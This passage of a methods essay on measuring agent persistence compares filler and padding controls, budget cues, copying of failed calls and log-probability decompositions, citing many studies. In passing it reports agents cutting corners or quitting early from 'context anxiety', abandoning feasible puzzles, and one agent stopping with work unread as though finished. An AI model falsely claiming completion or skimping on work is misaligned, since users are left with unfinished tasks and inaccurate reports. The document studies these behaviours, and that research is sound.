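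Q(8) − Q(2) = [Q(2, padded) − Q(2)] + [Q(8) − Q(2, padded)]

Length accounts for 4 points of the 20-point rise in quitting. The other 16 come from the content of the six extra failed attempts. If the padded agents had also quit in 30% of runs, length would be enough to explain the whole rise. Sinha and colleagues used an error-free history in the same way, to control for length when measuring accuracy.

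Without the unpadded arm, nobody can tell whether the filler changed anything. Splitting the effect between failure history and length also assumes that length has the same effect after two failures as after eight. If long contexts reduce persistence only in agents that have already failed many times, length accounts for some of the 16 points attributed to failure history.

### What each filler adds

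No filler adds length alone.

| Filler | Example | What it adds besides length |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | Thousands of spaces between the task and the next step | Input unlike ordinary text, with large losses in some models |
| Masked tokens | Text that the model's attention skips while the position count runs on | A long gap in positions |
| Random tokens | Word pieces drawn by chance | The look of a malfunction, which an agent may try to investigate |
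| Log identifiers | Rows of timestamps and serial numbers | Values that the agent may confuse with those in its task |
| Unrelated prose | Essays or chapters of novels | A topic, a mood and an unexplained change of subject |
| Unrelated completed work | Steps from a different, finished task | Signs of success, and examples to copy |

Text related to the task looks more natural but is harder to control. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), which padded agents' contexts to test their safety behavior, warns that a related passage can contain a hint that raises the success rate, or a mention of fraud or hate speech that raises the refusal rate. It also padded contexts with other complete tasks, and added a prompt to separate them from the real one. A persistence study needs that prompt even more, because we can't say an agent gave up on a task if it was unsure which task was open.

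### Whitespace and masked tokens

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that length does harm by itself. The researchers took short problems in math, coding and question answering and inserted irrelevant tokens between the evidence (the facts needed) and the question. To check whether a model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and scored any deviation as a miss. When essays filled the gap to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Overall, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as inputs grew.

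Du and colleagues then tried less distracting filler. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model still lost at least 7 points on every task and as many as 48. Next they masked the filler, so the models could not attend to it but the question was still 30,000 positions from the evidence. Both models lost at least 7.9 points. On coding problems, Llama lost 50 points with masked filler but only 19.4 with whitespace. This is odd if masking isolates the effect of length, because hiding the filler should not hurt performance more than leaving it visible.

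One explanation, from Liu (2026) in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, is that masking leaves a long gap in positions, which does not occur in training. Liu placed a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long context and asked for the code, with the same filler either visible or masked. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. At 32,000 tokens, the accuracy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters was 0.96 to 0.99 with visible filler and 0.48 to 0.54 with masked filler. The masked condition therefore reflects the positional gap as well as the length, and Liu concludes that masking is not a length control.

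Whitespace fails for a different reason. On multiple-choice questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked, and 36.0% with whitespace. At half the length, whitespace did no such harm. The damage also varies between models. In the tests by Du and colleagues, 30,000 whitespace tokens cost GPT-4o 1 point on multiple-choice questions and a Claude model 67.6 points. (The Claude figures need some caution, because the results for two of its four tasks are identical down to the decimal, which suggests a copying error.)

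Liu's title is too strong for reasoning tasks. Du and colleagues got their first large losses with visible essays, which are ordinary prose, and Liu did not test visible filler on multiple-choice questions beyond about 4,000 tokens. The retrieval result also comes from a single artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. As Liu allows, length may have almost no effect on performance when a model only has to look something up and still reduce it when the model has to reason.

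Ordinary visible text is fairly clearly the best padding for a persistence study, with an unpadded arm to measure how much the padding itself harms performance. Masking distorts positions and is impossible with models that outsiders can reach only through an API. Whitespace is also unsuitable.

### Rival values in the failed attempts

In the second half of the experiment, Liu replaced the neutral filler with statements of the same form as the evidence ("The secret code of the forest is ..."), some of which contradicted the evidence by giving the river a different code. Accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.21 at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the loss came from the contradictory statements. In shorter contexts, statements that shared the evidence's format without contradicting it explained at most 0.3% of the variation in loss.

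Failed attempts at one task contain many such rivals. Eight broken versions of a function give eight different bodies for the same name, and seven wrong answers to a puzzle give seven candidates for the same blank. An agent could lose track of the current version and quit because its transcript is confusing, rather than because it has failed. Neutral filler contains no rivals, so the 16 points left over in the opening example would include any effect of this confusion. It could help to add an arm that fills the space with several ungraded drafts of the same function, which introduces rival versions without any report of failure.

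The filler should not accidentally include details that the agent could confuse with those in the task. For example, log lines that mention a port number are a poor choice if the agent has to set a port. It is safest to rename every file, variable and person in the filler that also appears in the task.

### Repetition and placement

Looping a paragraph is the quickest way to fill 100,000 tokens, but the repetition may itself change a model's behavior. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) looped bureaucratic text that had no effect on answer quality in short contexts, and found that the behavior of a Claude Sonnet model drifted. A later run with varied bureaucratic text showed no change up to 150,000 tokens, and the paper now attributes the drift to the repetition. The later run is weak evidence because every distance stayed at √ln 2 to eight decimal places. That is the largest possible value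 of the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, so the measure could not have registered a further increase. Even so, varied text is easy to collect, so there is no good reason to loop a paragraph.

Repetition is hard to avoid when filler replaces text instead of adding to it. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a short neutral text, which changes both the content and the length of the history. To separate the two, it also tested a longer version, which repeated the neutral text until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. All but one of the 1,250 replacements in the final comparison matched exactly, and the exception had no words to match. However, texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, and the longer version differs from the short one in both length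 and repetition.

Where padding is placed can matter more than how much is added. In Serval's ledger task, the model counted its steps without error when there was no padding. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each message, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, and in all 20 runs on a second machine. The harness dropped each block after its step, so the median prompt at step 100 was only about 800 tokens longer (6,668 against 5,861). A shorter block that listed codes the model had already seen caused counting errors at more than twice the rate. Length explains this pattern poorly. The cause may be the text between the model and its own last answer, but a follow-up test of whether the block's form or content matters was inconclusive.

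Other work in the same steps, such as adding two numbers from the current message, showed no clear damage, although the data from one machine are compatible with an increase in errors of up to 62%. Checking whether padded agents can still do the next step could easily miss the harm to the count. An agent that has lost count of its attempts may also stop earlier or later than it otherwise would. Filler should therefore go into earlier turns and stay there, with the same real attempts between the filler and the decision in every arm.

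### Length and early stopping

None of these filler studies measures quitting. The closest evidence on persistence comes from *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), a benchmark of agents that work with simulated email, spreadsheets, databases and online shops. Each task's instructions stay the same while the data in the environment grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Over that range, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 96% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 72% to 21.3%.

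Agents also explored less than the larger environments required. For most models, the number of tool calls rose at first but leveled off at about 96,000 tokens, even though the amount to read kept growing. Zeng and colleagues describe the agents as becoming "impatient". In one run, an agent that had to list all the products in a shop that met certain criteria fetched the first 100, found no match and stopped, with more than 100 still unread.

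This result doesn't show that a longer context makes agents give up, for two reasons. First, a larger shop takes more work, so an agent that stops after a fixed amount of effort will leave more undone even if context length has no effect on it. Second, the agent in the example seems to have believed it had seen everything, which makes its stop a false claim of completion rather than a decision to give up. Padding would help with the first problem. The experimenter could keep the shop at 200 products, add 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, and see whether the agent still stops after the first page.

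Context length may not be the main cause of agents' decline. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine mostly small or older models chains of up to 32 dependent operations and attributed their decline to the number of steps. Success fell faster when Mittal shortened the context than when he kept the full history, but shortening the context also removed part of the model's record of its own work, so the comparison doesn't isolate length. Mittal's "padded" condition contains no filler and instead delivers all the operations in a single turn. Mittal's results are still a good reason to match the number of turns as well as the number of tokens, by spreading the filler over as many turns as the failures it replaces.

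### Budget cues

Some models begin to wrap up their work early as they approach what they treat as their context limit, Prithvi Rajasekaran reports in a 2026 Anthropic engineering post on harnesses for long-running agents. Engineers call this context anxiety. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was so strong that summarizing the history was not enough to get good work on long tasks. Opus 4.5 largely lacked it, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness.

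A model can misjudge how much context it has left. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the AI company Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it underestimated its remaining space, even when it had plenty. *Context Language Models* (2026) found that models become worse at estimating the length of their own context as it grows, and that simple hints improve their estimates considerably. Two arms with equal token counts may therefore still differ in how much room the agent estimates it has. For example, it might judge dense code and error traces to be longer or shorter than a novel chapter with the same number of tokens.

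Models can express concern about running out of space even when the context is short. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving disks between pegs in which each extra disk doubles the work. Every puzzle fitted well within the models' limits, but some models abandoned puzzles, saying the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73.4% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 66.3% for DeepSeek R1, and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Models overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24% in responses that expressed this concern, and underestimated them by 19% in the others. The models gave these estimates after finishing, so the results don't show that a wrong estimate made them stop.

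Giving agents an accurate readout of their remaining context removes some of the guesswork, but it also changes their behavior, in different directions for different models. When Zeng and colleagues showed agents this readout after each tool call, GPT-5.2's average run grew from 141,000 to 617,000 tokens and its success rate rose from 38.7% to 41.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2's average run shrank from 191,000 to 149,000 tokens, and its success rate fell from 10.7% to 4.0%.

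Newer models still react to budget cues. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) let four models summarize parts of their own history and warned them when space ran low. At a budget of 64,000 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 mostly responded to the first warning by giving its answer, while GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro mostly summarized and carried on. The wording of the instructions also made a good deal of difference to when Opus 5.5 summarized. When the instructions told the models to consider summarizing only once 85% of the space was in use, it almost never did. Without that sentence, at a budget of 128,000 tokens, it typically first summarized with 16% in use.

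A padded comparison therefore has to hold the perceived remaining budget fixed as well as the length. The simplest way is to turn off warnings, step counters and automatic summaries in every arm and keep the total far below the limit. Some models may have learned to track their own usage, though, and without information from the harness, each agent has to guess how much space remains. Alternatively, the harness can give both arms the same true statement of the remaining space just before the decision. The better choice may depend on the model, so a pilot should try both.

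A counter of remaining attempts is worse than a counter of tokens, because padding can't equalize it. If ten attempts are permitted, an agent with eight failures has two left, while an agent with two failures and some filler has eight left. The study therefore has to remove the counter.

### A neutral conversation as the baseline

Filler can also be a whole conversation in which nothing goes wrong. Dhoot and Shah (2026), in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma*, used one when comparing two generations of Google's open models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. They repeated the rejection protocol of Soligo and colleagues and found that Gemma 4's frustration rose over the turns but stayed far below Gemma 3's. They then edited each model's first six replies to sound more frustrated. Gemma 3 stayed at that level of frustration, while Gemma 4's frustration scores dropped immediately.

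To look for a reason, they measured how far each model's internal activations moved along the "assistant axis", a direction associated with the model's usual assistant character. The baseline was a neutral 20-turn coding conversation. Gemma 4 stayed close to it, while Gemma 3 moved much further away. A single short prompt would have been a worse baseline because activations may shift over 20 turns of any conversation, and comparing turn by turn removes that shift.

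But the coding conversation has a different subject from the rejection runs, as well as no rejections, and the two may differ in token count even with the same number of turns. Dhoot and Shah also used it as a baseline only for the activations, so the frustration scores have none. A better version for studying persistence would use the same kind of work in both conversations and end both with the same failed attempts and the same chance to quit.

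### Checking that a filler is neutral

Before the main experiment, the candidate filler should go to agents that have not failed at all. Several checks are cheap.

- Ask the agent, in a separate copy of the run, to recite the task and its constraints. Du and colleagues' exact-match test suits this well. If padded agents forget a requirement, their later behavior says little about persistence.
- Compare success rates on a solvable item with and without the filler, along with a running value that the agent has to carry, since Serval's blocks damaged only the count clearly.
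- In another copy, ask how much context the agent thinks it has used and whether its earlier work went well. The answers should not differ between fillers.
- Read a sample of the agent's reasoning for remarks about the filler. An agent that asks why it is reading a tax manual has noticed the manipulation.
- Count the tokens that the model actually received. *Measuring What Persists* first got its padding check wrong because the count left out cached tokens, which the API reports separately.

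The main test compares quitting rates with and without filler. The usual significance test is misleading here because finding no significant difference doesn't show that filler has no effect. If 5 of 50 agents quit in each arm, the observed difference is zero, but its 90% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +10 points, so the filler could still double the quitting rate. Serval reported a similar comparison between two blocks of text as inconclusive. The ratio of their error rates was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, far outside the margin of 0.8 to 1.25 fixed in advance.

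An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The experimenter states in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 5 points, and accepts the filler as neutral only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a quitting rate of 10%, the test needs about 620 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference. Fewer runs are enough if the failure effect under study is large enough to allow a margin of 10 points.

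A filler can fail this test even if its content is neutral, because length itself can make agents quit. Testing two or three very different fillers helps to tell whether the cause is length or content. If prose, log lines and ungraded work all raise quitting by about 4 points, length is the likely cause. If only the prose raises quitting, the cause is something in its content.

### A token budget for two arms

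For example, a coding agent might have to repair a program. The instructions, tool descriptions and task take up 6,000 tokens. Each failed attempt adds 4,000 tokens, made up of 1,500 written by the agent and 2,500 of test output. One arm of the study has eight failures, and the other has six filler turns followed by two failures.

| Part of the context | Eight failures | Two failures plus filler |
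|---|---|---|
| Instructions, tools and task | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Turns 1–6, written by the agent | 9,000 (failed repairs) | 9,000 (unrelated work) |
| Turns 1–6, returned by the harness | 15,000 (failing tests) | 15,000 (new material, no verdict) |
| Turns 7–8 | 8,000 (two failures) | 8,000 (the same two failures) |
| Total | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| Left in a window of 200,000 | 162,000 | 162,000 |

In the filler turns, the agent might reformat entries in a library catalog. The harness confirms receipt of each batch and supplies the next one, without giving feedback on correctness. It is worth matching the length of the agent's text and the harness's text separately, because a model may treat its own words differently from what it reads. The last two failures are identical in both arms, so the most recent result can't explain a difference in quitting. The text of these failures should not mention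 earlier attempts, since a remark such as "still the same error as before" would make no sense after the catalog task.

The token totals should agree closely. Xiao and Yu allowed a 5% difference in their matched search histories, but here that would permit a gap of 1,900 tokens, almost half the length of a failed attempt. Trimming the last batch of filler can bring the difference below 100 tokens.

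The unpadded arm, with two failures and no filler, has 14,000 tokens and so 186,000 left. Its comparison with the padded arm mixes length with remaining budget. If the harness states the size of the window, the experimenter can state 176,000 in the unpadded arm, which leaves 162,000 there too. The share of the window in use is then 8% instead of 19%, and an agent might respond to the share. Matching the share would take a stated window of about 73,700 tokens, which leaves only 59,700. The two can't be equal at once, because for a context of L tokens that fills a share s of the window, the remaining space is

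R = L(1/s − 1)

and equal values of R and s would force L to be equal as well. Running the unpadded arm with each stated window shows whether the choice makes any difference, provided that the model accepts the stated figure over whatever it learned in training about its own limit.

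## Separating the news of failure from the failed text beside it

Even when two transcripts match in tokens and turns, one can contain eight failed actions and eight messages saying that those actions failed, while the other contains neither. A model may copy the failed actions whatever the messages say. Because only the messages show that the actions failed, a study of whether failure changes an agent's behavior has to measure the messages' effect separately.

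### Copying from context

A language model that reads the sequence A B C A B will probably predict C, because C followed B the last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributes this to induction heads, a type of attention head, which is a part of a model that uses information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next there. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), two kinds of head can do this together in a two-layer model, and the mechanism is more complex in larger models. The rule works on arbitrary tokens, so a model can copy an action without any sign that the action is good.

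Copying also makes further copying more likely. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating a sentence ten times significantly raised its probability in every model tested, including versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the sentences that reach the highest probabilities are those that were likely to begin with. An agent's failed action was usually likely to begin with too, since the agent generated it as a likely next step.

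*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for copying in agents built on models of about 8 billion parameters. When a model wrote the tenth token of a new reply, it attended disproportionately to tokens around the tenth position of its earlier replies, as if those were worked examples. Attention to its own replies grew with the transcript, while attention to the messages it received stayed roughly level. Attention patterns alone don't prove that copying caused the next action. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers influenced its later ones about equally strongly whether the earlier answers were good or bad.

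A copied action can easily be mistaken for persistence. In one run from *Feedback That Backfires*, by Esmail Gumaan, a small model tried to save a number to a file with an invalid call. It sent the same call five times and then ran out of steps. It never quit, so a measure based on run length would rank it among the most persistent agents. In *SciAgentGym*, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 tool calls per task and GPT-5 averaged 3.41. By that count Qwen3-VL-8B was almost five times as persistent, but its accuracy was 23.4%, compared with 41.3% for GPT-5. The weaker models often called similar tools again without reducing their uncertainty.

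An agent can repeat itself without copying earlier text. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as a fallback that models, especially smaller ones, use when they are uncertain about the next token. An agent can also work out the same call again from the task. That may be why Qwen3-8B in *DeLoop* (2026) looped on 65.3% of tasks when the harness removed old history, compared with 29% when it didn't. To attribute a repeat to copying, an experimenter has to show that the presence of the earlier text made the repeat more likely.

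### A copying term and a meaning term

Gumaan made this comparison with six small models from four families, ranging from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test item presents one fixed decision point, with a goal, a few steps that succeeded, and a call that will fail. Gumaan computed the probability that a model would write exactly that call given different versions of the transcript, without having the model generate any text.

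Gumaan used two kinds of task. The first was a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and a calendar. Gumaan broke correct calls by fixed rules, such as leaving out a required argument or writing "September 19, 2026" where the tool expects 2026-09-19. The second was program repair, which paired correct Python functions that had been given small errors with real error output from the interpreter. Because rules produced the errors, every model faced identical items. If each model had supplied its own mistakes, the larger models' mistakes would have been rarer and harder, confounding model size with difficulty.

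The probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and it is usually tiny. Natural logarithms are easier to work with because they turn the product into a sum, which is measured in nats. An increase of 1 nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and an increase of 3 nats multiplies it by about 20.

Let a be the failed action and C the context before the attempt. Gumaan defines the corrective gain as

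G = log P(a | C) − log P(a | C, a, failure message)

G is positive when the failure record made the model less likely to write the same call again, as a harness designer would expect, and negative when the record made a repeat more likely.

To find out why, Gumaan paired the same action with a neutral acknowledgement ("Call recorded.") in place of the failure message. Adding and subtracting the log-probability under this third transcript gives

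−G = [log P(a | C, a, neutral) − log P(a | C)] + [log P(a | C, a, failure message) − log P(a | C, a, neutral)]

The first bracket, the copying term, compares a transcript that contains the action with one that doesn't, and neither includes the action's outcome. The second bracket, the meaning term, compares two transcripts that both contain the action and differ only in the response.

For SmolLM2-1.7B, the largest of the six models, the copying term is 11.67 nats and the meaning term is 2.24, which add up to 13.91, so G is −13.91. Suppose a call had a log-probability of −15 before the attempt, which is a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Adding the call to the transcript, followed by a neutral acknowledgement, raises the log-probability to −3.33, or 3.6%. Replacing the acknowledgement with the failure message raises it further, to −1.09, or 34%.

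In this example, copying supplies 84% of the nats but only about a tenth of the final probability. Adding nats multiplies the probability, so a meaning term of 2.24 nats raises it more than ninefold. Copying therefore explains most of the effect on log-probabilities, but it may not explain most of the effect on how often an agent repeats itself.

### What happened in the six models

On tool calls, G was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats, of which the copying term accounted for 83%. Spread over the length of a call, this makes each token about 2.8 times as likely.

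| Model | G | Copying term | Meaning term | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −23.92 | 21.69 | 2.23 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −18.62 | 16.08 | 2.54 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −13.91 | 9.91 | 4.00 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −21.50 | 18.25 | 2.78 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −12.41 | 9.42 | 3.26 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −13.91 | 11.67 | 2.24 | 27% |

(In the rows for Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B the two terms miss the total by a few tenths of a nat. The equation is exact for any single item, so the conditions probably cover slightly different items.)

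The last column gives the share of items on which the model would repeat the failed call exactly if it always chose the most probable next token. Before the failure, this share was zero for every model. G predicts this share poorly. Qwen3-0.6B has the second most negative G but never repeats a call, while Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B have the same G but repeat the call on 3% and 27% of items, respectively.

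A third measure compares the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's average share of the probability among these four rose from 0.06 to 0.54. This helps answer the objection that copying makes everything resembling the transcript more likely. The correct call did become more likely, by 4.30 nats, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its advantage over the failed call shrank by 13.12 nats.

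Gumaan tested three of the models on program repair, where G averaged −73.55 nats. Programs are much longer than tool calls, and the effect per token was again about one nat. The meaning term had the opposite sign on this task. For SmolLM2-360M it was −0.67, so the interpreter's error output made the faulty program about half as likely as a neutral acknowledgement did. The news of failure moved the model in the right direction, but a copying term of 71.02 nats outweighed this effect.

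### Changing the message and changing the text

For two of the models, Gumaan then varied how the harness records the failure. Each figure below is the change in the log-probability (in nats) of the failed call, compared with an ordinary failure record. Positive numbers mean a repeat became more likely.

| Version of the transcript | SmolLM2-135M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter failure message | −0.32 | −0.23 |
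| Longer message with a hint | −0.09 | −0.31 |
| Message that quotes the failed call | +1.31 | +0.10 |
| Failure placed before the successful steps | −0.94 | −0.82 |
| Added instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.06 | +3.61 |
| Same call fails three times | +3.29 | +4.78 |
| A different call fails instead | −15.71 | −11.71 |
| Description in place of the failed call | −21.68 | −11.05 |
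| Bare note that attempt 1 failed | −24.23 | −13.01 |

The length and detail of the error message hardly matter, even though the longer version names the argument that the model should have used. This makes the positive meaning term on tool calls harder to explain. Gumaan suggests that an error message has to name the tool and the faulty argument again, which encourages more copying. But the short message gives only an error category, and it lowered the log-probability by 0.28 nats on average, while the meaning term in these two models averages 3.1. Some other property of failure messages probably accounts for most of the meaning term.

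On average, a second failure of the same call adds 3.33 nats and a third adds just 0.70 more, for a total of 4.03. These rows are the most relevant to a study of failure history, but they lack a control. Gumaan did not run a transcript in which the same call appears two or three times with a neutral acknowledgement after each. Self-reinforcing repetition predicts a rise in that transcript too, so without it nobody can tell whether the increase comes from the extra failures or from the extra copies of the call.

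The placebo transcript reports a real failure, but of a different call from the one Gumaan scored. Replacing the real record with this placebo removed most of the effect, which suggests that a failure does not make just any plausible call more likely. The remaining effect may still be copying, because both calls are faulty versions of the same correct call and share much of their text. Gumaan suggests drawing the placebo from an unrelated call.

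The neutral acknowledgement is shorter than a failure message, so part of the meaning term might come from length. When Gumaan padded it to the same number of tokens, the copying term was 16.64 nats and the meaning term was 2.43, compared with 14.50 and 2.84 without padding. Each pair should sum to −G, but the sums are 19.07 and 17.34, so the two pairs can't come from the same set of items and models. The copying term is large with or without padding, and length doesn't explain it.

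"Call recorded" might also read as mild approval, so Gumaan repeated the decomposition with a message reporting success as the baseline. The meaning term then averaged only 0.80 nats and was negative for one of the six models. The size of the copying term is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the meaning term, which is the one of interest in persistence research, depends a good deal on what counts as neutral. This makes the success baseline a useful addition to the two neutral wordings that a persistence study needs anyway.

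**A description in place of the call.** The harness can replace the failed call with a line saying that the attempt failed and why, for example because an argument had the wrong format. Across all six models, this removed 76% of the effect. G was still negative in every model, between −2.24 and −6.60, so some of what encourages a repeat remained. The description still names the tool, while the bare note, which removed more of the effect, names nothing.

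Models may also copy meaning, which could explain some of the remainder. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that some attention heads copy exact tokens and others copy whole words or concepts. When they disabled the token-copying heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. A description of a failed call leaves out its exact wording but can still convey the idea behind it, which the model might then copy.

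A bare note is the cleaner way to prevent copying, but an agent that reads one doesn't know what went wrong and may well reach the same call again by sound reasoning. A description gives the agent a reason to try something else, but experimenters should generate descriptions by rule so that the wording doesn't vary with the failure count.

The instruction not to repeat left the log-probability of a repeat almost unchanged. It is also an impure control, because it begins by telling the model that some of its earlier calls failed, which adds a second report of failure. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes much larger coding agents that received a reminder after making the same call three times in a row. The repetition stopped immediately after 80 of 164 such reminders, but in 60 of those 80 cases the agent later started another repetition. Every run in which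 these repeats were counted included some form of assistance, so it isn't clear how many would have stopped without it.

### How far this carries over to larger models

All of Gumaan's models are far smaller than the ones behind current agents, and only the SmolLM2 family includes more than one size. In that family, G rose from −23.92 at 135 million parameters to −13.91 at 1.7 billion. The whole improvement came from the copying term, while the meaning term was 2.23 nats at the smallest size and 2.24 at the largest. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan reports the 37.6 billion figure to argue against relying on it.

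The use of constructed errors also limits these results. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so a call that a model would write half the time can gain at most 0.69 nats. Gains of 10 or 20 nats are possible only for calls that were very unlikely at the start. Before the failure, the failing call was never the most probable output for any of the six models, so an agent that always picks the most probable output would not have made these mistakes. A real agent's failures start from much higher probabilities, so they have less room to rise in nats, and the agent may be more likely to repeat them.

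*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that copying weakens with model size. The models chose among ten buttons with different average rewards after reading a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. Gemma2 2B pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. Gemma2 27B pressed it 14% of the time, close to the 10% expected from random choice.

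Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, ran an independent test similar to Gumaan's with Qwen-3.5-9B. They showed the model ten earlier programs for the same coding problem and measured how much including the worst program raised the probability the model assigned to that program. The rise was 0.416 nats per token without scores and 0.360 with the true scores shown. Showing the scores therefore reduced the effect of the program's text, as it should, but only by about 14%.

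Here too, the share looks different when measured in behavior. The model reproduced the worst program in 0.7% of its outputs when it saw no earlier programs, in 3.1% when it saw them without scores, and in 2.5% when it saw them with scores, so adding the scores undid about a quarter of the increase. The 0.416 figure probably also underestimates copying, because the comparison transcript still contained nine other attempts at the same problem. A numerical score also gives the model less information about a failure than an error message does.

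Larger models may also learn little from verdicts when they choose a new answer. Kwon and colleagues gave six models five earlier attempts at each problem with true, flipped or random scores. Only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem did better than a fresh start and also did better with true scores than with either kind of false score. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), models failed to learn effectively from their past answers when the history included wrong ones, but learned well when the harness kept only the right ones. Dropping the wrong answers also left more room for right ones, so copying of wrong answers is not the only possible explanation for the difference.

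Capable models still repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) counted the tasks in which an agent made the same call more than once. When agents planned one step at a time on questions that required searching Wikipedia, the share was 45.5% for Gemini-3-Flash, 39.5% for GPT-5-mini and 0.4% for Qwen3-235B. When Gemini-3-Flash wrote out a full plan and revised it only after a failure, its share fell to 5.9%. Yang and colleagues used a stricter criterion, three identical calls in a row, and found it in 34 of 1,080 coding agent runs.

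Copying is probably not the main cause in Gemini's case. In one printed example, the agent searched for a film director's occupations, received an error and sent the identical search again. In its reasoning just before the repeat, it described the first searches as still under way. The agent seems to have worked out the same step again rather than continued a pattern, but only a comparison with a neutral acknowledgement could settle this.

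### Scoring the choice to stop

Gumaan measured repetition, which doesn't show whether a model is more likely to quit. Repeating a call and quitting can both become more likely if other actions become less likely. To study persistence, the experimenter can score a "stop" action instead of the failed call.

The agent first needs a way to quit without claiming success. Gumaan instructs the model to reply with finish() when the request is fully satisfied, so the probability of that reply measures how likely the model is to claim success. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), a study of agent safety, takes a better approach by adding a dedicated quit action that ends the task immediately. Offering both finish() and a quit action is especially important when using a neutral acknowledgement, because an agent that reads "Call recorded" may conclude that the work is done.

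The same subtraction then applies:

news effect = log P(stop | C, a, failure message) − log P(stop | C, a, neutral)

The second term, which was the small remainder in Gumaan's study, is the quantity of interest here. The stop action should not appear anywhere in the earlier history, because the model could copy that as well, so histories in which the agent has already abandoned other items are ruled out.

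Copying can still distort the result, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose that before a failure an agent would stop with probability 5% and write the failing call with probability 6%. The failed text then raises the second figure to 54%. If all the other options shrink in proportion, stopping falls to 2.4%, and the agent looks more persistent although its choice between stopping and trying something new hasn't changed. The remedy is to leave the repeats out:

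P(stop | no repeat) = P(stop) / [1 − P(repeat)]

This is 5.3% both before and after. The experimenter should report it next to the raw figure, which better predicts how often the agent will stop.

Four versions of the history separate the failed text from the news that it failed. The percentages are invented and represent the chance that the agent stops after eight attempts, with repeats left out.

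| | Harness reports failure | Harness reports receipt only |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt shown in full | 30% | 12% |
| Each attempt replaced by a bare note | 28% | 10% |

The columns differ in the news and the rows in the text. In this example, the news adds 18 points in both rows, and the text adds 2 points in both columns. If the lower left figure were 12%, the news would matter mainly when the agent can see what it tried, perhaps because eight different failed methods are better evidence of a hopeless task than eight bare notes. Gumaan's probe includes every version except the one at the lower right, and only its ordinary failure record covers more than one attempt.

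The bottom row needs neutral filler to match the length of the top row. The eight attempts should also differ from one another. An agent has no reason to repeat a call after learning that the harness received it, so eight identical calls would look strange in the right-hand column only.

The experimenter can read the stopping probability directly only if the stop action is the next thing the model writes. Most current agents reason first, so the chance of stopping is an average over all the lines of reasoning they might produce. Many commercial models also don't provide the probability of a string the experimenter chooses. In both cases, the experimenter has to run the decision many times and count how often the agent stops. With a true stopping rate of 10%, 400 runs from one history give a standard error of 1.5 points, which is small enough to detect the 18-point effect in the table but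 not the 2-point one.

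## Rewording the feedback and the instructions

Comparing a failure message with a neutral acknowledgement shows the effect of the whole message, which contains more than the news of failure. "No, that's not right. Try again." includes a request for another attempt, which suggests that one is worth making. "Still wrong. Think harder." implies that the agent failed through lack of effort. Soligo and colleagues used both as neutral rejections. An agent that apologizes or quits after such a message may be reacting to something in it other than the news of failure.

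### Five layers of wording

Feedback and instructions have at least five layers, and each can change an agent's behavior in a way that looks like an effect of failure.

| Layer | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The answer is incorrect." | An apology is a conventional reply to any correction, so it is weak evidence of distress |
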